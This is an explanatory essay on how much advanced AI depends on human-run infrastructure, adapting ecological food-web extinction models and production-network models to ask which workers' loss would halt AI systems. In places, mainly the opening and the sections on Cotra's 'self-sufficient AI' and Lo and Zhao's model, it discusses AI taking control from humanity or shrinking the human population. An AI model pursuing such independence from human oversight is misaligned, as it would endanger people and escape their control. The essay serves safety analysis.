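# Advanced AI's Dependence on Human-Run Infrastructure, Studied with Network Models of Cascading Failure

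## What does it mean for AI to depend on people?

Advanced AI systems depend on a physical industry that people built and still largely operate. Miners dig the raw materials, factory staff tend the machines that make the chips, line crews keep the electricity flowing, and technicians replace the parts that fail. Could AI do without these people, and how soon would it stop running if they left? The answers bear on several debates in AI safety, including whether an AI system could take control from humanity and whether people could prevent that by withholding their work. Ecologists have a well-developed method for a similar problem. They map which species eat which, remove one, and trace which others are lost as a result.

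### What an AI system physically is

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists mostly of weights, a very long list of numbers that its developer sets by training the model on vast amounts of text. Training a leading model takes around 10^26 calculations, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). Afterwards, the weights are stored on servers, which run the model for each request, a process called inference. Weights are data, so they are easy to copy, but a copy does nothing until it has chips to run on.

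Those chips are mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate that customers had received the equivalent of about 15 million Nvidia H100 chips by late 2025. The GPUs sit in tall cabinets in data centres. One standard Nvidia cabinet holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans can't remove heat at that density, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, which carries it outdoors. Ostrovsky notes that less than half of a data centre's power reaches the chips, and cooling takes much of the rest. By mid-2026, AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York state's peak demand.

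The data centre also depends on a long supply chain. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an interactive atlas from 2026, traces that chain from quartz deposits to AI services through 109 stages and 213 dependencies. It marks 32 of the stages as chokepoints, where a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply.

### Running, replacing, growing

"Dependence" here covers three different needs, and an answer for one of them can be badly wrong for another.

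AI depends on people most immediately to keep it running. A data centre needs constant power and cooling, and somebody has to deal with equipment that trips, leaks or jams.

AI also depends on people to replace parts that wear out. How fast AI chips wear out is in dispute. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* draws on a 2024 Meta study of a training run on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faults in the GPUs or their memory caused 220 interruptions, a pace equal to about 9 percent of the chips per year. If every such fault killed a chip, and nobody repaired or replaced any, half the chips would still be working after roughly seven years. This estimate is crude, because losses would be slower if some of the faults didn't kill a chip, and faster if older chips fail more often, as they probably do.

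Other estimates vary widely. Critics quoted by SpaceDaily in December 2025 gave AI chips a realistic life of two or three years. Goedecke (2026) collected evidence for longer lives. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 chips, a model Nvidia introduced in 2020. Some of this disagreement arises because "lifespan" can mean either how long a chip works or how long it is worth running. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that an owner who is short of electricity may scrap a working chip because a newer one earns far more from the same power. That matters a great deal to a company's accounts but much less to the question of dependence, since an AI population with no new chips coming would have every reason to keep the old ones running.

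AI depends on people most for its growth. The record power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and people build these centres. OpenAI's Stargate project in Abilene, Texas, had about 3,000 workers on site in July 2025. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that human labour has always complemented machines, so accumulating more machines eventually leads to a shortage of workers. No industrial base in history has doubled itself many times over without reaching that limit. Even on that paper's account, people would have to help build the first capable general-purpose robots.

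A system can pass one of these levels and fail the next. For example, a well-automated data centre might run for some time with nobody in the building but still be unable to make chips.

### Self-sufficient AI, and a count nobody has made

The far end of the scale is "self-sufficient AI", a term proposed in January 2026 by Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Self-sufficient AI*, she offered it as a replacement for arguments over whether "artificial general intelligence" had already arrived, because she finds that term too vague to be worth fighting about. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself until it reached hard physical limits, even "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". In a later conversation with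 the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she described the test as whether, after a plague killed everyone, the AIs would keep the power plants running, repair what breaks, and go on to mine the quartz and etch the chips for more of themselves (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*).

The test requires all three levels at once. It also depends on what people have handed over to AI, not only on what AI can do. Suppose an AI system could run power stations through robots, but people still run them. If everyone died, the AI might fail because the robots weren't already in place, although Cotra allows that it might improvise. She considers it a strength of the definition that it depends on what has been handed over, because she expects companies to automate quickly once they can.

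The number of robots is also not enough to determine whether AI depends on people. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) distinguishes the size of the robot population from production autonomy, its term for a production chain that runs without people. Robots could reach production autonomy while still a small minority, or they could equal humans in number while still being made in factories that need human staff.

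Cotra describes full self-sufficiency as a late milestone, and she and Lee differ by decades on when AI might reach it. She thinks weaker versions will matter more for policy, above all how many people a given population of AIs still needs. She therefore asks for a detailed map of the AI production stack, showing how many people, machines and power plants sustain it now and how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She would then track the number of people needed over time. She guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions.

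Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation, raised a difficulty with the count. Chips need ores and ores need shipping, so it is hard to say where the AI industry ends and the rest of the economy begins, or whether to include the farmers who feed the technicians. Lee added that the work is scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something vital, somebody has to be at that mine.

A headcount would also not show how hard people are to replace. Losing a few hundred people might stop a whole industry if nobody else could service one kind of machine, while losing ten thousand might change little if others could do the same jobs. Telling these cases apart requires a network that shows who supplies what to whom.

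### Nodes, arrows and buffers

A hospital's operating theatre needs electricity, oxygen and a surgical team. We can represent this as a small *dependency network*, in which the theatre and each thing it needs are *nodes*, and an *arrow* runs from each needed thing to whatever needs it. People are nodes too. The surgical team is a *crew*, meaning the people whose work one function requires.

Electricity is an *essential input*, because the theatre stops without it however much oxygen is left. The public grid, on the other hand, is a *substitutable input*, since a diesel generator in the basement can take over. In shorthand:

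theatre works = (grid OR generator) AND oxygen AND surgical team

The generator also needs fuel and, eventually, a mechanic. If its tank holds two days of fuel, it has a two-day *buffer*, which is the time a function keeps going after it loses an essential input.

Now a storm brings down the grid and blocks the roads, so no fuel arrives. These first losses, which a modeller imposes on the network, are the *primary removal*. The hospital works normally for two days, and a visitor might conclude that it doesn't need the grid. Then the tank runs dry, the generator stops, and the operating theatre loses power. These later losses are *secondary failures*, and the chain of them is a *cascade*. Data centres have similar backup power. Epoch AI reports that the plans for one site in Project Rainier, a group of data centres for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 emergency diesel generators.

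*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates common-mode failure, in which one weakness or event takes out several services together, from propagation, in which one service's failure brings down another. A flood that disables both the substation and the basement generator causes common-mode failure, while the empty tank that puts out the theatre's lights is an example of propagation. Cotra's plague involves both, because it removes every crew at once and the machines then fail one after another as their buffers run out. The machines would keep working only if they had *closure*, which means that the machine functions supply all their own essential inputs and need no crew. Self-sufficient AI requires growth as well as closure.

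### The same question in a food web

An ecologist's food web is a dependency network whose nodes are species, with arrows from the eaten to the eater. *Threshold Extinction in Food Webs* (Bellingeri, 2011) describes the usual experiment, in which the modeller removes one species at a time in a computer simulation and counts the secondary extinctions, where a species dies out because it has lost everything it feeds on. The same method can be applied to the AI industry, with functions in place of species and inputs in place of food, to ask which parts of the industry would stop if a particular crew were gone. Both models need a list of nodes, a list of arrows, a rule for when a node fails, and a choice of what to remove. Simulation suits both because nobody can run the experiment on a real food web or the real AI industry.

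Foti, Pauls and Rockmore (2011), in *Stability of the World Trade Web over Time*, applied this method from biology to trade between countries from 1870 to 2006. They deleted countries in the most damaging order and measured the network's *robustness*, roughly how much they had to remove before half of all trade income was gone. Earlier work on food webs had found that denser webs were more robust, presumably because a predator with many kinds of prey can eat the others if one disappears. But Foti and colleagues found that denser trade networks were less robust on their main measure, and they suggest that lost income spreads more easily when there are more links. The same question can be asked in different fields, but the answers may differ, and much depends on whether the rule for failure fits the system.

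### From Butler to the missing study

Samuel Butler compared machines to species in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed on 13 June 1863 under the name Cellarius. Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, had recently read Darwin. He predicted that machines would one day rule people but treat them kindly because they would need them. People would feed the machines, cure them when they were sick and attend the birth of their young, which comes close to the three levels above. The letter also contains a removal experiment, in which every animal in Great Britain except man dies and all contact with other countries ceases. Butler thought the loss of human life would be fearful, and that if mankind disappeared the machines would be "as badly off or even worse". The letter therefore contains both Cotra's test and the ecologist's question.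 Butler expected the dependence to last until machines had reproductive organs of their own, and he remarked that people had an interest in giving them some.

Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, applied the idea to software. They wrote that computer viruses were not self-sufficient because people had to create them. They did not think this ruled out calling viruses alive, since many natural organisms can't live without others either, and they described the relationship as symbiotic. They suggested that later artificial organisms might redesign themselves and become autonomous. Their examples also show how easily human work is overlooked. They cite the mathematician John von Neumann's design for a machine that copies itself, but that machine lives in an environment full of spare parts, which leaves open who makes the parts. They also mention that factories produced Macintosh computers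 with almost no human intervention, which may have been true of the factory floor but leaves out everyone who made the components and kept the power on.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) opens with Butler's remark. It models a human and an AI population that affect each other's growth, with people restoring AI systems after shared failures. Under its assumptions, AI that cannot restore itself cannot reduce the human population to zero, because the AI weakens as that population shrinks. But the model treats human help as one pooled quantity, so losing a thousand power-line workers would have the same effect as losing a thousand chip engineers.

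The parts of a fuller study exist separately. Globaia maps the AI supply chain with nodes and arrows, but its nodes are materials, machines and firms, not crews. Ecologists have the removal method. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* considers cascades in the opposite direction, through the services that society might come to run on AI. A literature search up to December 2026 found no published study that puts the crews on such a map, removes them, and counts what fails.

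## How do ecologists work out which species die when others disappear?

The removal method needs only a food web and the rule that an animal species dies out when it has nothing left to eat. The rule is crude, and much of the later research is about whether it predicts too many extinctions or too few. The order in which the modeller removes species affects the results just as much as the rule does.

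### A web of five species

The standard procedure goes like this:

1. Draw the food web.
2. Remove one species.
3. Delete every consumer that now has no prey left.
4. Repeat step 3 until a pass through the web deletes nothing.
5. Choose the next species to remove and go back to step 2.

In *Network structure and biodiversity loss in food webs*, Dunne, Williams and Martinez (2002) added two details. *Basal* species, which have no prey (mostly plants), disappear only if the modeller removes them, because the procedure assumes that sunlight and soil remain available. A cannibalistic species counts as starved once its own kind is the only food left.

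For example, suppose a web has five species. A and B are plants, C eats A, D eats both A and B, and E eats C. If A is removed, the first pass deletes C, which has no food left, but keeps D, which can still eat B. The second pass deletes E, which ate only C. The third pass deletes nothing. After one removal, the web has lost three of its five species, including E, which never ate A.

Suppose the modeller removes B first instead. Nothing else dies, since D still has A. But D, like C, now depends entirely on A, and if A goes next, all three animals die. Losing B left the animals more vulnerable, even though it caused no other extinctions at the time.

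### Putting a number on robustness

Dunne and colleagues measured robustness as the share of species that the modeller has to remove before at least half of all species are gone, counting both removals and secondary extinctions. Ecologists call this R50. Removing A first gives an R50 of 1/5, or 0.2, the lowest score a five-species web can have. Removing B first and then A gives 0.4. The highest possible score for a large web is 0.5, which occurs when there are no secondary extinctions and the modeller has to remove half the species one by one.

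The other common measure uses the whole *extinction curve*. Burgos, Ceva and colleagues, in *Why Nestedness in Mutualistic Networks?* (2007), defined it for networks of plants and the animals that pollinate them. The horizontal axis shows the share of animal species removed, the vertical axis shows the share of plant species still alive, and robustness is the area under the curve. The same idea works for the five-species web if the modeller removes only plants and tracks the three animals:

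| Plants removed | Animals left if A goes first | Animals left if B goes first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| One | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Both | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

With straight lines between the points, the area is about 0.42 if A disappears first and 0.75 if B does. *Are Nested Networks More Robust to Disturbance?* points out that the area can reach 1, while R50 can't exceed 0.5. Scores on the two measures therefore can't be meaningfully compared with each other.

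Webs that collapse in different ways can have the same value for either number. For example, a web that declines steadily has an area of 0.5, and so does one that loses nothing until the halfway point and then everything at once.

### Random losses and lost hubs

Around 2000, researchers found that the Internet and many other networks keep working when random nodes fail but break into pieces when they lose their best-connected nodes. Solé and Montoya, in *Complexity and Fragility in Ecological Networks* (2001), made the same comparison in three of the richest food webs then available: the Ythan estuary in Scotland, Silwood Park in England and Little Rock Lake in Wisconsin, with 134 to 182 species each.

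When the researchers removed species at random, secondary extinctions stayed rare even after heavy losses, but they were up to 95 times higher when the researchers always removed the species with the most links. In the preprint of their study, half the species had become isolated once 22 percent had been removed from the Ythan and Little Rock webs, and once only 7 percent had been removed from the Silwood Park web. The published figures differ somewhat.

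Ecologists compiled the Silwood web by starting from a single shrub, Scotch broom, and tracing upwards to whatever fed on it, so the web contains only one plant. When Dunne and colleagues removed the best-connected species from their version of the web, the broom went in the first or second step and the entire web vanished. That collapse comes from how ecologists compiled the web, since real insects in the park have other plants around them.

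Dunne and colleagues had a much larger sample of 16 webs, each with 25 to 172 species. They merged species that share exactly the same predators and prey. They removed species in four orders: at random (1,000 sequences per web), most connected first, most connected first but sparing the basal species, and least connected first. After each removal, they recounted the links among the surviving species before choosing the next one to remove.

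All 16 food webs lost more species when the best-connected species were removed first than when species were removed at random. In the four sparsest webs, removing the best-connected fifth of the species caused secondary extinctions of roughly 60 to 100 percent, while removing a random fifth caused about 20 percent in one web and under 10 percent in the other three.

What separated fragile webs from robust ones was *connectance*, the share of all possible feeding links that actually exist. With *S* species and *L* links, it is *L*/*S*². The number of species made no significant difference. Dunne and colleagues fitted these curves, where *C* is connectance:

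R50 = 0.651 + 0.162 ln *C* (most connected first)

R50 = 0.571 + 0.067 ln *C* (random order)

According to the formulas, a sparse food web with 3 percent of its possible links loses half its species after about 8 percent are removed if the best-connected go first, or 34 percent if removals are random. In a dense web with 30 percent of its possible links, the figures are 46 and 49 percent, so the order of removal hardly matters.

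The denser webs also had thresholds. Those of intermediate density showed few secondary extinctions until 20 to 30 percent of species had gone, and the densest showed few until 40 or 50 percent had gone. Past the threshold, each further removal of a well-connected species did roughly four to eight times as much damage as before, so the early removals alone would have made such a web look safe.

Some of this follows from the rule itself, since a predator that starves only when its last prey disappears will look safer if it has more prey. Whether extra links protect a species in nature depends on whether it can live on any one of its foods, an assumption that later models challenged.

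Counting a species' links can also mislead about the effect of losing it. Dunne and colleagues describe a British grassland food web with eight grasses and 53 insect species above them. Three of the grasses are each eaten by only one species. Losing marram grass, one of the three, causes no further extinctions because the insect that eats it also eats another grass. But when cocksfoot disappears, a specialist wasp starves, followed by a parasitic wasp that lives on the first and a third wasp that lives on both. Losing cocksfoot and the remaining grass of the three eliminates nine insect species in total.

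### Which species is the modeller allowed to remove?

Memmott, Waser and Price (2004), in *Tolerance of pollination networks to species extinctions*, got a far more reassuring result. They used two very thorough field records of which insects visit which flowers. One, from Pikes Peak in Colorado, covered 97 plant species and 275 pollinator species, with 918 links. The naturalist Charles Robertson collected the other in Illinois over 22 years, and it covered 456 plant species and 1,428 pollinator species, with 15,265 links. Memmott and colleagues removed pollinators from these networks and counted a plant species as extinct once it had lost every visitor.

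When pollinators were removed at random, most plant extinctions came only after 70 to 80 percent of the pollinators had gone. When the pollinators with the fewest links went first, almost none of Robertson's plants went extinct until only ten pollinators were left, fewer than 1 percent of the total. Even when the best-connected pollinators went first, the number of plant species fell roughly in a straight line, with no sudden collapse.

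Two features of the networks explain this tolerance. First, pollinators outnumber plants about three to one, and few plants (18 percent in Colorado, 11 percent in Illinois) rely on a single visitor. Second, the networks are *nested*, meaning that specialist pollinators, which visit few kinds of plant, mostly visit plants that generalists visit too. A plant with only one or two visitors therefore tends to have a generalist among them, and generalists disappear last if the losses start with specialists.

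But Memmott and colleagues attributed most of the contrast with food webs to the fact that they had removed only pollinators, whereas the earlier studies removed species at any level. When they put plants and pollinators in one pool and removed the best-connected species of either kind, the Colorado network collapsed at 21 percent removals and the Illinois network at 22 percent. The networks were the same as before, and only the choice of which species could be removed had changed. They defended removing only pollinators by arguing that pollinators face a higher risk of extinction than plants do, which is a claim about the threat that cannot be inferred from the network.

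Burgos and colleagues showed how much the order of extinctions affects the result. In a perfectly nested network, if the pollinators with the fewest links disappear first, every plant survives until the last pollinator is gone, so the area under the curve is 1. If those with the most links disappear first, the area equals the share of possible plant-pollinator links that exist. The Colorado network has 918 of a possible 26,675 links, so a perfectly nested network with the same numbers of species and links would score 1 in the first case and about 0.03 in the second. Burgos and colleagues concluded that nesting is the most robust arrangement only where species with few links are more likely to die out.

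### Finding the bottlenecks in advance

In *Who dominates whom in the ecosystem?*, Allesina and Bodini (2004) adapted the *dominator tree*, a tool from computer science, to identify critical species beforehand, which removing species one after another doesn't do. They add a root node, which represents the outside source of all energy, and connect it to the basal species. Species X *dominates* species Y if every route from the root to Y passes through X. If X disappears, no energy can reach Y, and Y dies out.

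In the five-species web, A dominates C, and both A and C dominate E. No species dominates D, because energy can reach it through either plant. To draw the tree, place each species directly after the last bottleneck on its supply line:

root → A → C → E

root → B

root → D

If any one species disappears, every species further along its branch dies too. D is attached directly to the root, so the loss of any one other species cannot starve it.

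Allesina and Bodini built these trees for 13 food webs with a total of 969 nodes. About 91 percent of the nodes dominated only themselves, so removing any one of them would starve no other species. Another 5 percent would each starve one other species if removed. Each of the remaining 4 percent would cause between 3 and 30 losses, including its own. On average, a random removal eliminated 2 to 3 percent of the species in a web, but the worst single removal eliminated 36 percent in one version of the Ythan web and everything in Skipwith Pond, an English pond whose whole web depends on dead organic matter.

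The tree also corrects a mistake in the step-by-step rule. For example, two species of fish might eat each other's young and otherwise live on one species of snail. If the snail disappears, step 3 deletes neither fish, because each still has the other as prey. Under the rule, they would survive for ever by eating each other. In the dominator tree both fish die, because every route from the root to them runs through the snail. Loops like this become important in industrial supply networks, where power stations and mines depend on each other.

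A single tree doesn't show the effects of combined losses. D has no dominator, but it dies if A and B both disappear, and the modeller has to rebuild the tree after each removal to find this out. The tree also covers only the supply of food, so it can't show what happens to prey when their predator disappears.

### Dying before the last prey is gone

A species that has lost nine of its ten foods is surely in trouble, yet under the standard rule it is as safe as ever. *Bayesian networks*, which pass probabilities along the arrows of a web, allow for partial losses. Häussler, Barabás and Eklöf (2020), in *A Bayesian network approach to trophic metacommunities*, give the chance that a consumer dies out as

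*P* = *π* + (1 − *π*) × *w*(*f*)

Here *π* is the chance that the species dies out even with all its food available, *f* is the share of its food species that have disappeared, and *w* is a curve that rises from 0 when none of them have disappeared to 1 when all of them have.

When D loses A, *f* is one half. If *π* is 10 percent and the risk rises in proportion to the loss, D's chance of extinction is 55 percent. Häussler and colleagues also tried a curve on which the early losses do little harm, which gives D a 13 percent chance of extinction, and one on which they do most of the harm, which gives 97 percent. The web and the removal are the same in all three cases. If B might also disappear, the modeller works out D's risk for each combination of plants present and absent, multiplies it by the probability of that combination, and adds up the results. The calculation runs from the plants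 upwards, so it works only in webs without loops.

Eklöf, Tang and Allesina (2013), in *Secondary extinctions in food webs*, compared Bayesian networks with simulated populations and got the best match from an S-shaped curve, on which the first losses have little effect, the middle ones have a large effect, and the last few add little more. With that curve, the Bayesian network predicted most of the simulated secondary extinctions. They also found that an approach based only on the web's structure predicted less well when top predators disappeared first. This is a serious weakness because people have hunted and fished large predators especially heavily.

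The simulated populations in such tests come from *dynamical* models, which use equations to track how each species' population changes as it eats and gets eaten. In these models, damage can also travel down the food web. If a predator disappears, one of its prey may multiply and use up the food that other species rely on. Under the standard rule, removing a top predator can never starve another species, because nothing eats it.

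Curtsdotter, Binzer and colleagues (2011), in *Robustness to secondary extinctions*, ran the same kinds of removal on dynamical models and on fixed webs. The fixed webs were generally too robust, especially for certain removal orders. Orders that began at the top of the web did almost no harm in the fixed webs, but in the dynamical models they could be as destructive as the worst orders that began near the bottom. On average, the mildest order in the dynamical models did about as much damage as the worst order that spared basal species did in the fixed webs.

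Dynamical models need growth rates, feeding rates and many other quantities that ecologists have measured for few real communities. Keyes, McLaughlin and colleagues give this as a reason for using fixed webs in *An ecological network approach to predict ecosystem service vulnerability to species losses* (2021). A dynamical model with invented numbers isn't obviously better than a fixed web with observed links, though Curtsdotter's comparison suggests which way the fixed web is likely to be wrong.

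### New prey, and links that do harm

Switching to new food, by contrast, can prevent extinctions. If C could learn to eat B once A had gone, C would survive, and so would E. Dunne and colleagues acknowledged that their rule may overstate extinctions because it allows a species only the prey already in the record. Keyes and colleagues report that food-web models that include such switching, called *rewiring*, have fewer secondary extinctions.

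In *Deleting species from model food webs*, Quince and co-authors combined population dynamics with animals that adjust what they eat. They tested the removal of each species separately in 400 model webs. Usually only a few other species died out, and no web came close to collapse. These results seem at odds with Curtsdotter's, but the removals in that study were cumulative, while here each web lost only one species at a time and the survivors could adapt. A system that can survive any single loss may still collapse after several.

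*A simple stochastic model for complex coextinctions in mutualistic networks* (Vieira and Almeida-Neto, 2015) challenged the belief that more links make a network safer. It modeled networks of species that help each other, such as plants and pollinators, and dropped the assumption that a species dies only when its last partner does. In the model, losing any partner brings some risk of death, and the risk is higher if the species relies heavily on such partnerships and if that partner mattered a lot to it. Under these rules, robustness fell as connectance rose, the reverse of the food-web result.

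A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every species has *k* partners, depends on them entirely, and has a 1-in-*k* chance of dying whenever it loses one. Removing one species then causes one further extinction on average, because each of its *k* partners has a 1-in-*k* chance of dying. Each species that dies in the cascade has *k* − 1 other partners, so its death causes (*k* − 1)/*k* more extinctions on average. If *k* is 2, that is half an extinction per death, and the cascade adds up to about two further extinctions. If *k* is 10, it is nine-tenths per death, and the cascade averages ten. Real networks are finite and their chains overlap, so the true totals would be smaller. Under the standard rule, the same removal would cause no further extinctions in either network.

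*Plant survival and keystone pollinator species in stochastic coextinction models* confirmed that such models predict lower robustness than the standard rule does. The gap was widest for species that had many partners and depended heavily on them. The paper used real estimates of how much plants need pollination, which varies widely because some plants can fertilise themselves.

Whether an extra link helps or hurts a species depends on what the link does. If D can live on either A or B, having the second plant protects it against the loss of the first. If D needs both, or suffers badly from losing either, the second plant is another species whose loss can harm it. The hospital example made the same distinction between substitutable and essential inputs, which a list of who eats whom doesn't show. This ambiguity may also explain why Foti and colleagues found that denser trade networks were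 less robust.

Other models use intermediate rules. Jones and colleagues (2024) mention models in which a species dies once it has lost more than a set share of its total interaction strength. Baumgartner, Almeida-Neto and Gomes, in *A novel coextinction model considering compensation and new interactions in ecological networks*, allowed survivors to rely more on their remaining partners and to find new ones similar to those they lost. In their simulations, well-connected networks again had fewer cascades and fewer extinctions, while strongly nested networks had more cascades. The effect of connectedness has now reversed twice, each time because modellers changed the rule for how a species responds to a loss. Bane, Pocock and James (2018) remarked in *Effects of model choice, network structure, and interaction strengths* that modellers had worked harder at adding biological realism than at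 checking how much their choice of model affects the answer.

### Which losses end something people use?

All of these measures count species, so losing a beetle counts as much as losing a salmon. Keyes and colleagues instead asked which extinctions would end the benefits that people get from an ecosystem. They took the food webs of three salt marshes, one in California and two in Mexico, with 107 to 136 species each. They added seven nodes to each web for services (six for the marsh with no fishery): birdwatching, waterfowl hunting, fishing, carbon storage, water filtration, stabilising the shoreline and damping waves. An arrow runs from each species to every service it directly provides, and a service ends when the last species providing it is gone.

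They then simulated removing species in 12 different orders. Some started with the service providers, and others with *supporting species*, which provide no service directly but feed the providers, either directly or through other species. To rank the supporting species, Keyes and colleagues adapted PageRank, the algorithm Google built to rank web pages. An imaginary walker starts at a service and wanders down the food web, moving from each species to one it eats. A species scores highly if the walker often lands on it.

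Removing the providers necessarily ended every service but left much of the food web intact. Removing the supporting species from most to least important collapsed both the services and the web faster than any other order of removal. Little happened until about 20 percent of these species had gone, and then the services failed in quick succession. Removing the least important supporting species first caused no such collapse. A conservation plan that protected only the ducks and the fish would have missed the most important supporting species.

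Services with many providers generally lasted longer. Those that rely on animals high in the food web, such as birdwatching, tended to fail sooner, although this pattern reversed when removals began near the bottom. Across all marshes and removal orders, the robustness of the services correlated closely with that of the food web (rank correlation 0.88), which is partly to be expected because the services depend on the same species.

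Services also proved more fragile when Keyes and colleagues weighted providers by their total mass. Under the all-or-nothing rule, a service counts as fully intact if one provider survives, even if that provider is a rare plant that contributes almost nothing to the service. Ross, Arnoldi and colleagues (2021), in *Universal scaling of robustness of ecosystem services to species loss*, added a middle layer of functions, which species perform and which sustain the service. They applied this model to more than 250 real networks and traced the robustness of a service to a few simple features of the links between the layers. This approach is closer to the problem of AI than a plain food web is, because the concern with AI is whether one particular output continues, not how many parts of the industry survive.

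### How well do the predictions match real extinctions?

Direct tests are scarce. Most of the comparisons above are between models, so they show that fixed webs and dynamical models disagree, but not whether either matches nature.

Gotelli and Ellison (2006), in *Food-Web Models Predict Species Abundances in Response to Habitat Change*, experimented on the small communities of invertebrates that live in the rain-filled leaves of a carnivorous pitcher plant. They changed the volume of water and removed the top predators, then compared several statistical models of the results. Models built on the food web predicted population sizes better than models based on water volume alone or on a single keystone species. This is good evidence that feeding links affect how many animals there are, but it does not show which species die out.

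Fossils record real extinctions from the distant past. *Extinction cascades, community collapse, and recovery across a Mesozoic hyperthermal event* reconstructs marine food webs from before, during and after an extinction at a time of rapid warming. It then compares 13 simulated removal scenarios with the groups of animals known to have vanished, to infer which kinds of animal died first and caused the other extinctions. Choosing the scenario that best fits the record is a sensible way to reconstruct a past disaster, but it largely takes for granted the model's rule for which species die when others disappear. With 13 scenarios, one may also fit fairly well by luck.

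In the standard procedure, a link breaks only when a species disappears, and no new links form. Robertson's Illinois network allows a check on both assumptions. According to WashU's *Walking in the footsteps of 19th- and 20th-century naturalists*, the ecologists Burkle and Knight surveyed part of it again about a century later. Of 532 links between plants and bees, 406 were gone. Missing bee species accounted for 45 percent of the lost links. Contrary to the first assumption, the rest had broken for other reasons, such as habitat fragmentation or bees and flowers no longer being active at the same time. The survey also found 120 new links, which contradict the second assumption.

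There is also little evidence on the order in which species actually disappear, although the simulations are sensitive to it. *Species abundance, not diet breadth, drives the persistence of the most linked* examined the loss of pollinators in two contrasting places, and attributes the persistence of the best-connected species to their abundance rather than their varied diets. If this holds widely, poorly connected pollinators tend to disappear first, which is the order of loss that plants survive best. This pattern would not protect plants from a threat that singles out common pollinators, such as a honeybee disease.

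## What must change before the method fits an industrial supply chain?

The rule for when a node fails has to change first. In the basic food-web procedure, an animal species survives as long as it has one kind of prey left. Under that rule, a factory could lose its electricity and keep running on raw materials alone. Industry also has stocks, repairs, circular dependencies, partly working plants and managers who look for new suppliers, and a food web leaves out most of these.

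### One prey left, or one part missing

Let *x* be 1 for a node that works and 0 for one that has failed. The food-web rule is then

*x*(consumer) = the highest *x* among everything it eats

For a factory whose inputs are all essential, the rule is the reverse:

*x*(factory) = the lowest *x* among everything it needs

The five-species web from the previous section can also represent a small industry if we keep the arrows and relabel the species. Plant A becomes a power station, and plant B becomes a sand quarry. C is a machine shop that needs only power, D is a glassworks that needs power and sand, and E is a repair yard that needs only the machine shop's parts.

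| Removed | Further losses if one input is enough | Further losses if every input is essential |
|---|---|---|
| Quarry | None | Glassworks |
| Power station | Machine shop, repair yard | Machine shop, repair yard, glassworks |

Under the food-web rule, the glassworks goes on making glass out of electricity after the quarry closes, which is absurd. But the strict rule is too harsh if there are several quarries. Most real functions need a combination of the two:

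*x*(factory) = the lowest, over all inputs, of the highest *x* among that input's suppliers

The odds of survival differ enormously between these rules. Suppose each supplier independently has a 10 percent chance of failing. An animal with ten kinds of prey has about a one in ten billion chance of losing them all. A factory with ten essential inputs, each from a single supplier, has a 65 percent chance of stopping. Adding a second supplier for each input lowers that to about 10 percent. But in calculating connectance, a spare supplier and a new essential input each count as one more link.

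### Which inputs are essential?

Treating everything a company buys as essential also produces absurd results. Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues (2021) point out in *In and out of lockdown* that the steel industry buys from restaurants, presumably for canteens and client dinners. Under the strict rule, closing restaurants would stop steel production.

The model covered the British economy during the first Covid lockdown, divided into 55 industries. Industry analysts at IHS Markit judged whether each industry could keep producing for two months without a given input. They scored an input 1 if it was critical, 0 if not, and 0.5 if in between. Steelmakers, for example, need iron and energy to keep producing, but they can go without restaurants and management consultants for quite a while.

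The in-between inputs call for partial output, so *x* has to be able to take any value from 0 to 1. One version of the model used

output = ½ × (1 + share of the input still available)

With half of such an input gone, the industry produces at 75 percent, and with all of it gone, at 50 percent.

Pichler and colleagues then compared five production rules, ranging from one in which every input is essential to one in which any input can replace any other, under six assumptions about how many people the lockdown kept from work. Their original forecast, published in May 2020, assumed that only a shortage of critical inputs would stop production. It predicted that GDP would fall by 21.5 percent in the second quarter, close to the later official estimate of 22.1 percent. The Bank of England had forecast a fall of 30 percent, and the median of other forecasts was 16.6 percent. Under the two most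 severe labour shocks, the rule that treats every input as essential overestimated the downturn by about 30 percentage points.

The middle rule did well, but this is only one event. Under the mildest labour shock, the strict rule missed by only about 4 to 6 points, while all the looser rules underestimated the downturn by 8 to 12 points. An overly strict rule can therefore look accurate when the assumed shock is too mild, and the total alone won't reveal the mistake.

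The analysts' answers also apply only to about two months without an input, which is partly why Pichler and colleagues stopped their simulation at the end of June 2020. A plant might do without replacement bearings for two months but not for two years. The AI industry's list of essential inputs therefore grows the longer people are away, and a modeller would need separate lists for different time spans.

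The model treats labour as a limit on output. If an industry loses a third of its workers, it can produce at most two-thirds of its previous output, and no other input can make up for the loss. This seems reasonable for a whole industry but more doubtful for a single crew, because a control room that needs four people may manage with three and be unable to operate with one. Even the harshest lockdown scenario removed only 28 percent of labour on average, so the model's success is weak evidence about what happens when all the workers are gone.

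### Stocks, repairs and loops

The first version of the same study, *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), compares inventories to the capital that protects a bank from losses, since both absorb shocks that start elsewhere in the network. In the model, each industry holds a certain number of days' supply of each input, uses some each day and reorders. Better inventory figures later improved the model's performance.

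Once a network has buffers, a cascade has a timetable. If nobody repairs or restocks anything, each function stops at the time

*T*(factory) = the lowest, over all essential inputs, of (*T* of that input's last working supplier + days of stock)

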